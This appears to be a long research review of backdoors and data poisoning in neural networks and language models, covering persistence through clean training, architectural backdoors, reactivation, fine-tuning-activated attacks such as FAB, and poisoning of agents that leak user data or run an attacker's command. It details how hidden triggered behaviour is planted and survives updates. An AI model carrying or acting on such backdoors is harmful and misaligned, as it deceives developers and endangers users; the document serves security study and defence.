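The researchers tested three backdoors. One made the model produce gibberish, and it still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts after the clean training. It remained effective when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Another made the model repeat confidential text from its prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, it extracted more of that text than a handwritten attack did on clean models. The third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but it did not work after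 clean training. Triggered answers often became incoherent, but they were not consistently less safe than those of clean models.

A fourth attack used no trigger and shifted the model's preferences between products or its beliefs about simple facts. It also survived, so persistence is not limited to backdoors. However, Zhang and colleagues set a low bar by counting an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model.

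### From pre-training to a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended this work to agents that act on a user's computer. They pre-trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% poison at random positions. The simulated attacker could only add documents to the pre-training data.

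The clean training that followed had three stages. Supervised fine-tuning used about 150,000 examples, roughly half of which taught the model to use a computer's command line. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for solving 200 command-line tasks.

The planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. Hu and colleagues tested two triggers. The "ordinary" trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a normal request from someone at that company. The "rare" trigger was a string that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent would read, such as a web page.

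Hu and colleagues generated 32 responses to each of about 1,000 test prompts per trigger. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one response contained the command, reasoning that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare trigger, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

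The appendix also gives the rates for a single try, which are much lower. These are the averages after all three stages, from three training runs per model:

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, at least one of 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least one of 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
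| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

An attacker cannot always make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. In one run of the 4-billion model, the rare trigger worked on 4.0% of single tries. If every try on every prompt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 32 tries would succeed on 73% of prompts. The measured figure was 20.0%, so the backdoor worked repeatedly on some prompts and almost never on the rest.

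The control experiments leave little doubt that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without the poison never produced the command. After the clean training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without a trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of ability. The ordinary trigger also worked just as well with file paths that were not in the poisoned documents.

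Success rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Individual runs varied widely, with final success rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% for the ordinary trigger. The largest model tested is tiny by commercial standards, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in the models that most people use.

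### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two forms, demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations, which Zhang and colleagues had also used, were sample conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as technical notes, that stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. All the rates above are for poison written as declarations.

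Demonstrations did far worse than declarations. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the final rate of succeeding at least once in 32 tries was 3.2% for demonstrations and 92.7% for declarations. With the rare trigger, the rates were 0.0% for demonstrations and 10.5% for declarations.

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations then overwrite. Declarations may instead teach something closer to a belief, and training a model to use tools does not correct a false belief. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by examining the models' internals. If it is right, developers have a harder job, because declarations look like normal text and are more difficult to filter out of the data.

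The attack was much weaker with less poison. With the rare trigger, it succeeded against the 4-billion-parameter model at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of prompts at 0.1% poison, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Hu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor persists even at the lowest ratio. That conclusion depends on a single run and about 14 of 1,000 prompts, though the same tasks without the trigger produced no successes. In further runs with only 250 poisoned documents, the final success rate was zero at every model size they tried.

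### Clean training that opposes the planted behaviour

In other experiments, a short round of clean training was enough to disable a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning that made a model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 24,500 training examples, or 2% of those that taught the model to refuse, gave a success rate above 90%. After clean preference training, the model's responses to harmful requests were about the same with the trigger as without it.

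Hu and colleagues took their preference data from the same public collection of helpful and harmless answers, yet their backdoor was unaffected. Much of the difference is probably due to the planted behaviours. This kind of preference training strengthens a model's refusal of all harmful requests, so it can weaken a backdoor that makes the model comply with them, even if the trigger never appears in training. The same data do not train the model against running a particular command. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern, since safety training defeated their harmful-compliance backdoor but not the ones that produced gibberish or leaked text.

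*Sleeper Agents* fits less well, because safety training failed to remove the backdoor even though a hostile reply is neither helpful nor harmless. But the models already gave good answers without the trigger, so the training had little to correct.

Supervised fine-tuning has also greatly weakened backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fine-tuned backdoored models on German questions with English answers, a stand-in for safety data. About 100 of these examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. Similar training reduced it to close to zero in Pythia-6.9B, an open model. Surviving one kind of clean training is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor will survive another.

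### Backdoors in the structure of a model

Updates change a model's weights but normally not its architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that determines which calculations the model performs. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the architecture.

One backdoor adds a path from the input image to a late layer of an image classifier. Fixed operations on this path check for the trigger. If the trigger is absent, the path adds almost nothing and the classifier works as usual. If it is present, the path adds numbers large enough to outweigh the rest of the calculation. The operations that detect the trigger have no trainable weights, so training cannot adjust them.

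To test durability, the researchers compared the architectural backdoor with two attacks that change the weights. One was BadNets, the small-patch attack from the previous section, and the other edited a trained network's weights by hand. A simulated user fine-tuned a backdoored classifier for German traffic signs on Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data and BadNets faded gradually, but the architectural backdoor kept working.

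In a harsher test, the user threw away all the weights and trained the same architecture from scratch on pictures of faces. This removed both weight-based backdoors, as expected, but the architectural one still reduced the classifier to random guessing when the trigger was present. Hidden behaviour can therefore pass between versions through the architecture as well as through old weights and data, and retraining from scratch on clean data does not remove an architectural backdoor.

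The attacker does not know what the later weights will be, so this version of the attack can make the classifier fail but cannot control which wrong answer it gives. If the detector reacts to ordinary images during training, the network can learn to cancel out its effect. Anyone who examines the architecture closely can also find the extra path, although many developers copy published model code without checking it.

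A backdoor can also be added to the computation graph, the list of operations stored in a finished model file. Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, tested this on a small network that detects people in camera images. The backdoor hid people in 100% of triggered images, both before and after clean fine-tuning. For comparison, they planted another backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned images. Clean fine-tuning cut its success rate from 74% to 36%, the same rate at which the clean model missed people in triggered images.

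The comparison unfairly favours the graph attack, because the fine-tuned backdoor was weak from the start and had lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by about nine points. Ring and Divyanshu also work for HiddenLayer, a security company that sells a scanner for such backdoors. Still, their main result is unsurprising, because fine-tuning adjusts weights and does not remove operations. A developer could get rid of the added operations by loading only the weights into a trusted copy of the architecture.

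### Post-training and years of updates

The language-model experiments do not reproduce years of periodic updates. Hu and colleagues put each model through three stages of clean training once, on fixed datasets, whereas Li and colleagues carried out 15 updates on images that kept drifting. A sceptic can accept that backdoors survive post-training and still expect them to fade over many updates. (Architectural backdoors escape this objection, since no number of weight changes affects a part that has no trainable weights.)

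The objection matters little for products such as GPT-4o, whose major updates each started from a pre-trained base model. A backdoor in the base model goes through post-training once per version, and any weakening in one version does not carry over to the next. The experiment by Hu and colleagues matches this case well.

Losses can add up when a developer keeps fine-tuning the latest version. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the rare trigger's success rate fell by about a quarter during reinforcement learning, from 13.8% to 10.5%. If three further updates each removed the same share, the rate would fall below 5%. The ordinary trigger's success rate did not measurably decline, but the training runs differed too much to rule out a small drop. A relative loss of 5% per update would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size, yet it would reduce a success rate of 92% to 33% after 20 updates.

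The later stages were also fairly light. Preference training of the 4-billion-parameter model took 25 minutes, compared with almost eight hours for supervised fine-tuning, so its failure to weaken the backdoor is little evidence that longer training would also fail.

In another respect, post-training is a tougher test than a routine update. Teaching a model trained on web pages to hold conversations and issue commands changes it much more than a month of drift does. The experiment cannot show how much this weakened the backdoor, because the models could not yet use the conversation format properly when supervised fine-tuning began. With the ordinary trigger, the backdoor's average success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 30.2% to 92.0% during that stage, as the model learned the format in which the backdoor could appear.

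Continued pre-training on newer text would more closely resemble updates on drifting data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes backdoors as seemingly robust to continued pre-training but vulnerable to its simulated safety training. An attacker who supplies the weights can also use PersistBD, a method developed by Zhan and colleagues, to prepare a backdoor before release that is meant to withstand the developer's later training.

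## The view that updates hide or awaken behaviour without removing it

An attack success rate near zero means that the trigger no longer works on the tested inputs. The attacker's changes to the weights may still be there, but a later change may be cancelling their effect. If so, a further change could bring the backdoor back, and a developer who has watched it fade over several updates would have no good reason to treat the model as clean.

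Researchers have gathered two kinds of evidence for this view. In some experiments, a backdoor worked, seemed to disappear and then came back, which is known as reactivation. In others, a model behaved well when the attacker released it and misbehaved only after its new owner fine-tuned it on clean data. In both cases, experimenters need to try the same procedure on a model that never had the hidden behaviour, to show that it would not plant a backdoor just as easily or cause the same misbehaviour.

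In the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the suppressed hostile sentence came back without any new poisoning when the models learned to talk normally again. Most reactivation experiments make it easier for the behaviour to return by letting the attacker poison the model again or change the trigger.

### Relearning from a few poisoned images

Sha and colleagues found that a cleaned classifier relearned its old backdoor faster than a classifier that had never had a backdoor learned a new one. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues made the same comparison for five newer defences. They planted backdoors in an image classifier by poisoning 5% of the CIFAR10 training data, then cleaned it. One defence pruned suspicious neurons, three used modified forms of fine-tuning, and one reconstructed the likely trigger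 and trained the model to ignore it. Every defence brought the attack success rate below 6%.

The researchers then fine-tuned each cleaned model for five passes on 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned. They did the same to a model that had never had a backdoor, and to one cleaned by "exact purification", which means training on correctly labelled images that contain the real trigger. Developers cannot normally do this because they do not know the trigger. The table gives the attack success rates after the extra training. SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image, and LC leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct.

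| Attack | Poisoned images | Five ordinary defences | Exact purification | Never backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5 | 100% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Blended | 1 | 55–100% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| SSBA | 10 | 69–94% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| LC | 2 | 90–100% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

After any of the five defences, a single poisoned image was enough to make the Blended backdoor work again on most images. The cleaned models must have kept something that the other two lacked.

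The contrast is sharp partly because Min and colleagues chose the numbers of poisoned images to produce a sharp contrast. They warn that using ten BadNets images instead of five would have raised the clean model's rate considerably too. The leftover backdoor therefore reduces the number of poisoned images an attacker needs, but an attacker who can poison slightly more of a later update could do without it. It doesn't help an attacker who poisons the data once and then loses access, unless clean training can also bring the backdoor back.

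### Changing the trigger instead of the model

Attackers who cannot alter a cleaned model's training data may still be able to choose its inputs. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) adjusted the trigger without changing the cleaned model's weights. They searched for a single faint pattern that, when added to triggered images, would activate the backdoor again. The pattern could change each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range. Averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR10, the success rate after cleaning ranged from 2% to 57% across six defences. With the adjusted trigger, it ranged from 85% to 98% when the attacker could see the weights, and from 43% to 75% when the attacker could only send images and read the model's scores.

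These figures overstate how much of the backdoor was left. Faint patterns of this kind, known as adversarial perturbations, can fool most image classifiers whether or not anybody has planted a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues ran the same search on models that had never had one. These are the success rates when the attacker could see the weights:

| Images and network | Never backdoored | Backdoored, then cleaned |
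|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR10, VGG | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |

On CIFAR10 with the ResNet, most of the apparent reactivation would have happened without any backdoor. Only the gap between the columns is evidence that something remained, and it was 9 points in this case and 31 on Tiny ImageNet. When the attacker could only send images, this first gap shrank to 3 points (59.9% versus 57.0%).

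Min and colleagues ran into the same problem. They trained a small network to add a faint pattern to each triggered image, so that the cleaned model would respond as if it had been retrained on poisoned data. At first the patterns also fooled clean models. They then penalised patterns that also worked on an exactly purified model. The resulting patterns raised the attack success rate on cleaned models by an average of 66 percentage points and hardly affected a clean model. The penalty therefore partly explains the low rate on the clean model. When the attacker prepared the patterns against one defence but the developer had used another, the average success rate was 32%.

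### Traces inside cleaned models

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the network. They picked out the neurons that reacted most strongly to the trigger in the backdoored model, then measured how similar their activity on triggered images was in the cleaned model. If D is that similarity for the cleaned model and C is the similarity for a model that never had a backdoor, the score for one layer is

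(D − C) / (1 − C)

and the "backdoor existence coefficient" is the average over all layers. It is 1 for the original backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. If D were 0.8 and C 0.3, for example, the score would be 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. The coefficient stayed high in many models whose attack success rate had fallen almost to zero, and in most cases a higher coefficient went with easier reactivation.

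The coefficient was especially high after feature shift tuning, although that defence cut the average attack success rate to 2.4%. Zhu and colleagues point out that the method gives the last layer new weights, which mainly breaks the link between the network's internal response to the trigger and the attacker's label. A network can detect a pattern without changing its output, so a high coefficient shows that parts of the backdoor remain, but not that it still works.

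Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and cleaned models in varying proportions. With the ordinary defences, the trigger worked again on more than 20% of images in mixtures where the backdoored model made up more than half. After exact purification, the rate stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80%. The ordinary defences had evidently stopped changing the weights as soon as the trigger failed, which left the models close enough to the backdoored state for a little training to restore it. The researchers built a defence that uses reconstructed triggers to push the weights further from that state. After renewed poisoning, the average attack success rate of the defended models was 4.6% on CIFAR10 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The defence lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR10 by roughly two points.

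In October 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues extended this line of work to models that describe images and answer questions about them. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), they took the difference between a model's weights before and after backdoor training and split it into its main directions of change. Most lay within 30° of a direction that clean fine-tuning also produces. A few lay more than 70° away, and removing these reduced the attack success rate to zero. Existing defences kept at least 93% of the change along these few directions, even where they had made the trigger fail. However, these directions did little when the researchers discarded the rest of the fine-tuning, so their presence alone does not amount to a working backdoor.

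Yang and colleagues then re-poisoned defended versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. As few as 50 poisoned samples restored high attack success rates in models cleaned by two older pruning methods, whereas planting the original backdoor had taken about 300. The rate rose much more slowly in models cleaned with OrthoPurify, the researchers' own method, which deletes the odd directions.

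Only Fine-Pruning provides a real case of return, because it had cut the two attacks' success rates to 0.6% and 3.7% in this test. The other pruning method had left them at 60% and 51%, so its backdoors had never gone away. The comparison also lacks a model that never had a backdoor, and such a model might have learned a good deal from 50 samples. OrthoPurify's slow rise suggests otherwise, but its model had directions deleted and so is not equivalent to a clean one.

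The same study shows another way a near-zero rate can mislead. Clean fine-tuning reduced the success of a Blended attack on Qwen3-VL-8B, a similar model, from 97.5% to 0.2%. It also reduced the model's score on ordinary questions from 83.6 to 8.7, so the backdoor stopped working as part of a general loss of ability.

### Poison at two stages of training

The language-model study closest to these experiments is *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, which tested a backdoor for harmful requests in Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The researchers trained the models on pairs of answers using two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model on the pairs directly. The other method trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then uses its scores for reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO. When the pairs were clean,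 both methods brought the attack success rate close to zero in every model tested.

The researchers then poisoned the pairs as well. In some pairs they added the trigger to the question and swapped the labels, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. These are the results for DPO on the smallest model:

| Poison in supervised fine-tuning | Poison in preference pairs | Attack success rate |
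|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The 0.5% and 1% are shares of different datasets, so their sum does not measure the attacker's effort, although the paper describes the combination as a better use of the same 1.5% budget. The 0.5% is only about 22 of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse.

With PPO, poisoned preference pairs alone had almost no effect, even at 5%, and the same was true of poisoned fine-tuning followed by clean PPO. Combining the two produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted even when 10% of the pairs were poisoned. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model gives. A model that always refuses gives no harmful answers to reward, but one that already has a backdoor from fine-tuning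 gives them whenever the trigger appears.

The researchers conclude that clean preference training had merely deactivated the first dose of poison. The DPO runs with no poison in the first stage make this doubtful. Poisoning 1.5% of the pairs achieved 92.8% without a first dose, so the second stage could plant the backdoor almost on its own, and the first dose only made the attack slightly more effective and faster to learn. The PPO runs are better evidence that the first dose mattered, because the second dose did almost nothing without it.

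Neither set of runs shows that the effect of the first dose survived clean training, because no clean training came between the two doses. The poisoned preference training started from a model whose backdoor had not yet been suppressed, so it may only have preserved a backdoor that clean training would have removed.

A three-stage experiment fills this gap. The researchers planted the backdoor in supervised fine-tuning, applied clean DPO and then ran PPO with 5% of the pairs poisoned. The backdoor largely failed to come back in either Llama 8B or Qwen3 8B. When they poisoned the DPO stage instead, the backdoor persisted through PPO. The clean update therefore seems to have removed the backdoor in the one test that resembles a clean update followed by a poisoned one. This does not prove complete erasure, since poisoned PPO is a weak way to plant anything, and a stronger method might have revived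 remaining traces of the backdoor.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave each stage its own trigger, as if two attackers had acted separately. They used a clean reward model to score answers to harmful requests, with lower scores for more harmful answers. After DPO, Llama's average score was 1.14 without a trigger, −5.23 with the second attacker's trigger and 0.44 with the first attacker's. The small drop for the first trigger may mean that some of the first backdoor survived, or that the model had learned to react a little to any added phrase. After PPO, the first trigger made no measurable difference.

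### Models that misbehave only after fine-tuning

A supplier of weights, unlike a data poisoner, can prepare a model so that the customer's own training brings out the bad behaviour. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Steps*, showed this for language models with a method called FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviours). In its basic form, the update acts as the trigger, so the input doesn't need to contain one.

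FAB works by simulating the customer. Let θ be the weights the attacker will release, and ft(θ) the weights after a short round of fine-tuning on general-purpose data. Let L be the model's error on examples of the bad behaviour, so that L is low when the model misbehaves. The attacker looks for weights that minimise

a × (difference between θ and a well-behaved model) + b × L(ft(θ)) + c × L(θ + noise)

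where a, b and c set the balance between the terms, and the first term compares the two models' answers. That term keeps the released model normal. The second rewards weights that turn bad after fine-tuning. Because the attacker does not know what data the customer will use, the third rewards weights that turn bad after small random changes of any kind. The released model thus occupies a small patch of good behaviour with bad behaviour all around it. Noise alone had no effect in tests, and the simulated fine-tuning worked much better with noise than without it.

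In the most striking test, the researchers planted compliance with harmful requests in a version of Llama-3.2-3B. They then fine-tuned both this version and the ordinary model on four harmless datasets. The table shows how often each complied.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary model | FAB model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
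| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the prepared model looked slightly safer than the original. Both became less safe afterwards. Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safety training, which is why the original model got worse, but the preparation accounts for most of the prepared model's increase in unsafe behaviour.

Injected advertising is a cleaner test, because ordinary models never drift towards naming a particular brand. FAB was less effective here. After fine-tuning on programming, mathematics or medical questions, prepared versions of two small models named the brand in 11% to 65% of their answers. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, they did so in only 0.1% and 0.6%. Alpaca consists of ordinary questions with ordinary answers, so it trains against the advertising. Another planted behaviour, refusing harmless requests, also failed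 to appear after fine-tuning on Alpaca and reached about 25% at best with other data. As with the backdoors that preference training defeated, the planted behaviour largely failed to appear when the clean data trained against it.

The customer's fine-tuning choices can sharply weaken FAB, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe it as robust to them. In their tests of advertising in a 1-billion-weight model, fine-tuning on medical questions with the usual settings gave a rate of 43.6%. The rate fell to 0.6% when the learning rate was doubled, 2.5% with a different optimiser, and 8.8% when only a LoRA adapter was trained. Longer training also weakened the behaviour. With fine-tuning on mathematics, the rate was 26.1% at 2,000 steps and 8.2% at 10,000, so behaviour that one update awakens may fade over later ones. However, an attacker who publishes a model for thousands of people to fine-tune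 can tolerate many failures.

The preparation also lowered the 3-billion-weight model's scores, from 68.5 to 56.4 on a mathematics test and from 56.7 to 42.7 on a programming test. The method needs much more computation than normal fine-tuning. The researchers did not test it on models with more than 3 billion weights, so it remains unknown whether it would work on the far larger models behind commercial products. Their main advice to users is to repeat safety tests after fine-tuning a downloaded model instead of relying on results from before the fine-tuning.

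### Backdoors built to resurface

The same idea works for backdoors that do have a trigger. Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in image classifiers and then hid it by training only some of the layers on triggered images with their correct labels. The rest of the network still contained the backdoor. When the victim later fine-tuned the model on clean images, this upset the balance between the layers that had kept the backdoor hidden.

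Across three networks and two kinds of trigger on CIFAR10, the attack success rate was at least 96% after the backdoor was planted, at most 0.6% after it was hidden, and between 49% and 94% after clean fine-tuning. By Li and colleagues' measure, the backdoor has a survivability of zero because its success rate is already below the threshold at release. A developer who knew the trigger and tested it before deployment would find nothing wrong.

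Min and colleagues had used the same kind of data for exact purification, the only treatment in their comparison that reliably resisted renewed poisoning until they developed their own. Both procedures brought the attack success rate close to zero, but they differed in how much of the network they changed, which that rate does not measure.

Drift did not prevent the awakening. When Shin and Park repeated the test with heavily compressed images, the final success rate fell in four of the six combinations and rose in two, but it was never below 42%. In the fine-tuning experiments of Li and colleagues, by contrast, larger drift made ordinary backdoors disappear sooner. The awakening depended more on which layers the customer fine-tuned, and the success rate occasionally stayed below 10% when the customer fine-tuned more of the network.

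Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues tried to overcome that weakness in *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026). In their attack, the victim downloads a vision encoder and fine-tunes all of it for a new task. Earlier methods often failed under these conditions, with success rates of 1% to 3%. In one case, a backdoor made with FAB worked before the victim's fine-tuning and almost disappeared afterwards, the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

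The new attack first looks for a trigger that has no effect on the original encoder but works on simulated fine-tuned copies. The attacker then trains the encoder on the backdoor and the victim's likely task together, and suppresses the backdoor before release. Jin and colleagues found that this joint training was critical to success. Clean fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by 57 points on average, and the highest final rate was 97%.

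Some of these rates can overstate an attack's effect because they count images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class as successes. On tissue slides with only two classes, one older attack scored 57% this way, but the trigger changed the model's answer on only 1.9% of the images outside the chosen class. The researchers therefore also report this stricter rate. Their own attack reached 72% on the slides by the stricter measure, using a ResNet-50 encoder tested on images from a hospital absent from the fine-tuning data. In another test, the attacker prepared the encoder with one collection of aerial photographs and the victim fine-tuned it on another. The stricter rate there was 87% for their attack and 18% for FAB.

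The attacker has to know roughly what the encoder will be used for and which class to target, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks. The attack therefore suits a chosen victim better than a model released to everyone. They tested seven defences. Six either failed to remove the backdoor reliably without seriously damaging the model or allowed it to reappear after further clean fine-tuning, and the seventh works only on one family of encoders. A backdoor that a developer had apparently removed could therefore return through an ordinary clean update, with no new poisoning and no change to the trigger.

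## The view that each update is a new security risk

A fourth view is that the update itself creates new risks, whereas the previous views concern behaviour already in the model before the update. Each round of training brings in data, and sometimes weights, from outside the company. It can also weaken safeguards that worked in the previous version. Anyone with access to both versions can compare them to learn about the new data.

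### Poisoned documents in a large dataset

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested whether a huge training set would dilute the effect of a few bad documents, as a developer might expect, by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers gave each model about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

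The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few to create the backdoor.

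The largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attacker did not need more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's. At the 0.1% poison ratio that Hu and colleagues used in their main experiments, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the same length for the largest dataset.

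Fine-tuning, which is closer to a routine update, gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. A developer therefore cannot make an update safe just by adding more clean data.

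However, 250 documents is not a general threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues tested this with a more complex behaviour. Their lowest poison ratio, 0.0005%, came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents contained. At that level, the backdoor in their largest model survived post-training but rarely worked. Their experiment cannot show whether the number of documents or the poison ratio matters more, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

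Poisoned data in a later update may be more likely to leave a backdoor in the released model than poisoned pre-training data. If the developer releases the model straight after fine-tuning it, a backdoor from the fine-tuning data doesn't have to survive any further training.

### How the risk adds up

Suppose each update has a chance p of containing enough poison to plant a backdoor, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of n updates is poisoned is then

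1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to a model that its developer updates once a month. The values of p are only illustrations.

| Chance per update | Within one year (12 updates) | Within five years (60 updates) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 45.3% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 95.4% |

The risks from different updates are probably not independent, because an attacker who gets into a developer's data once can probably do it again. In the extreme case, an attacker either has access all year or has none. The chance of any poisoning during the year is then only p, the same as for a single update, but if it happens, all twelve updates are poisoned.

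The table also counts backdoors that have since faded. A backdoor with a survivability of two updates works in the version that first contains it and in the next two, so the current version is unsafe only if the attacker poisoned one of the last three updates. If p is 1%, the chance of that is about 3%, however long the developer has been updating the model. For a survivability of s updates, the chance is roughly (s + 1) × p when p is small.

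A developer who never updates a model avoids this risk, but any backdoor from the original training remains. If the chance of such a backdoor is p₀, regular fine-tuning lowers the overall risk only when p₀ is greater than (s + 1) × p. That could be true of a language model trained on the open web and updated with carefully checked data, but it is less likely for a product trained on vetted data and updated with data from anonymous users. If backdoors do not fade, updates can only add to the risk.

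An attacker with lasting access can also renew a backdoor before it fades. Li and colleagues tested whether poisoning more updates, up to five, makes a backdoor last longer after the attacker stops. It generally did, but the effect varied with the attack and the dataset, and the researchers stress that it is not guaranteed.

Their schedule of rising and falling learning rates also removed these backdoors, but only after the poisoning had ended. The schedule is unlikely to help much while the poisoning continues, because training that fits the new clean examples will also fit the new poisoned ones.

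### Datasets and weights from other organisations

Developers often get training data and starting weights from suppliers, who may be easier for an attacker to reach than the developers themselves. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that attackers could hijack coding agents by poisoning the datasets or checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) used in post-training. They describe how this can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's computer.

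An attacker who gets hold of a checkpoint may be able to add a backdoor without further training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent a backdoor. The same research found that agents running on the most advanced models could detect the abnormal weights. Kobie (2026) reported in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

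Ordinary security checks give limited protection against a backdoored update. A developer can detect tampering during delivery by comparing a downloaded file's digital fingerprint with the one the supplier published, but this would not expose a backdoor that was already there when the supplier made the fingerprint. Scanning for malicious code would miss it too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model runs no malicious code, because its harmful behaviour is learned.

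Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested several supply-chain attacks on AI agents. They trained open models with 3 to 8 billion weights to do customer-service tasks with software tools or to complete tasks on websites. The planted behaviour was sending the user's confidential information to the attacker's server. In one attack, a data supplier slipped poisoned examples into the fine-tuning set. In another, the developer started from a backdoored model and fine-tuned it on clean data.

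The researchers also introduced an attack that requires no direct access to the dataset or the weights. Developers often save money by having a powerful "teacher" model carry out tasks on real websites, then training a smaller model on records of what it did. An attacker who controls one of the pages can place instructions there that trick the teacher into the harmful action. The teacher's record, including the trigger and the action, then enters the training data. An ordinary attack on the teacher would affect only that one task, but here the smaller model learns the behaviour and repeats it after release.

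In the customer-service experiment, 200 of the 4,000 records (5%) were poisoned in this way, compared with 1,242 of about 54,000 (2.3%) in the website experiment. Boisvert and colleagues report that all three kinds of attack worked, and that a small number of poisoned examples could make an agent leak user data more than 80% of the time. The agents remained good at their normal tasks.

Later reinforcement learning made the agents better at those tasks without removing the backdoor. The rewards depended on whether the agent completed the task, so an agent that leaked the user's data while doing so could still earn the full reward. The release rules for the oil-field model and the recommender have the same weakness, because they test whether a new version does its job well.

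The researchers also tried four guardrail models, which check data or behaviour for signs of danger, and one method that inspects the weights. None of them reliably stopped the attack, and some raised too many false alarms to be practical. The result for backdoored starting models should be read with some caution, because poisoned examples made up 25% or 50% of their training data. Only someone who controls the training could include that many, but a malicious supplier would have that control.

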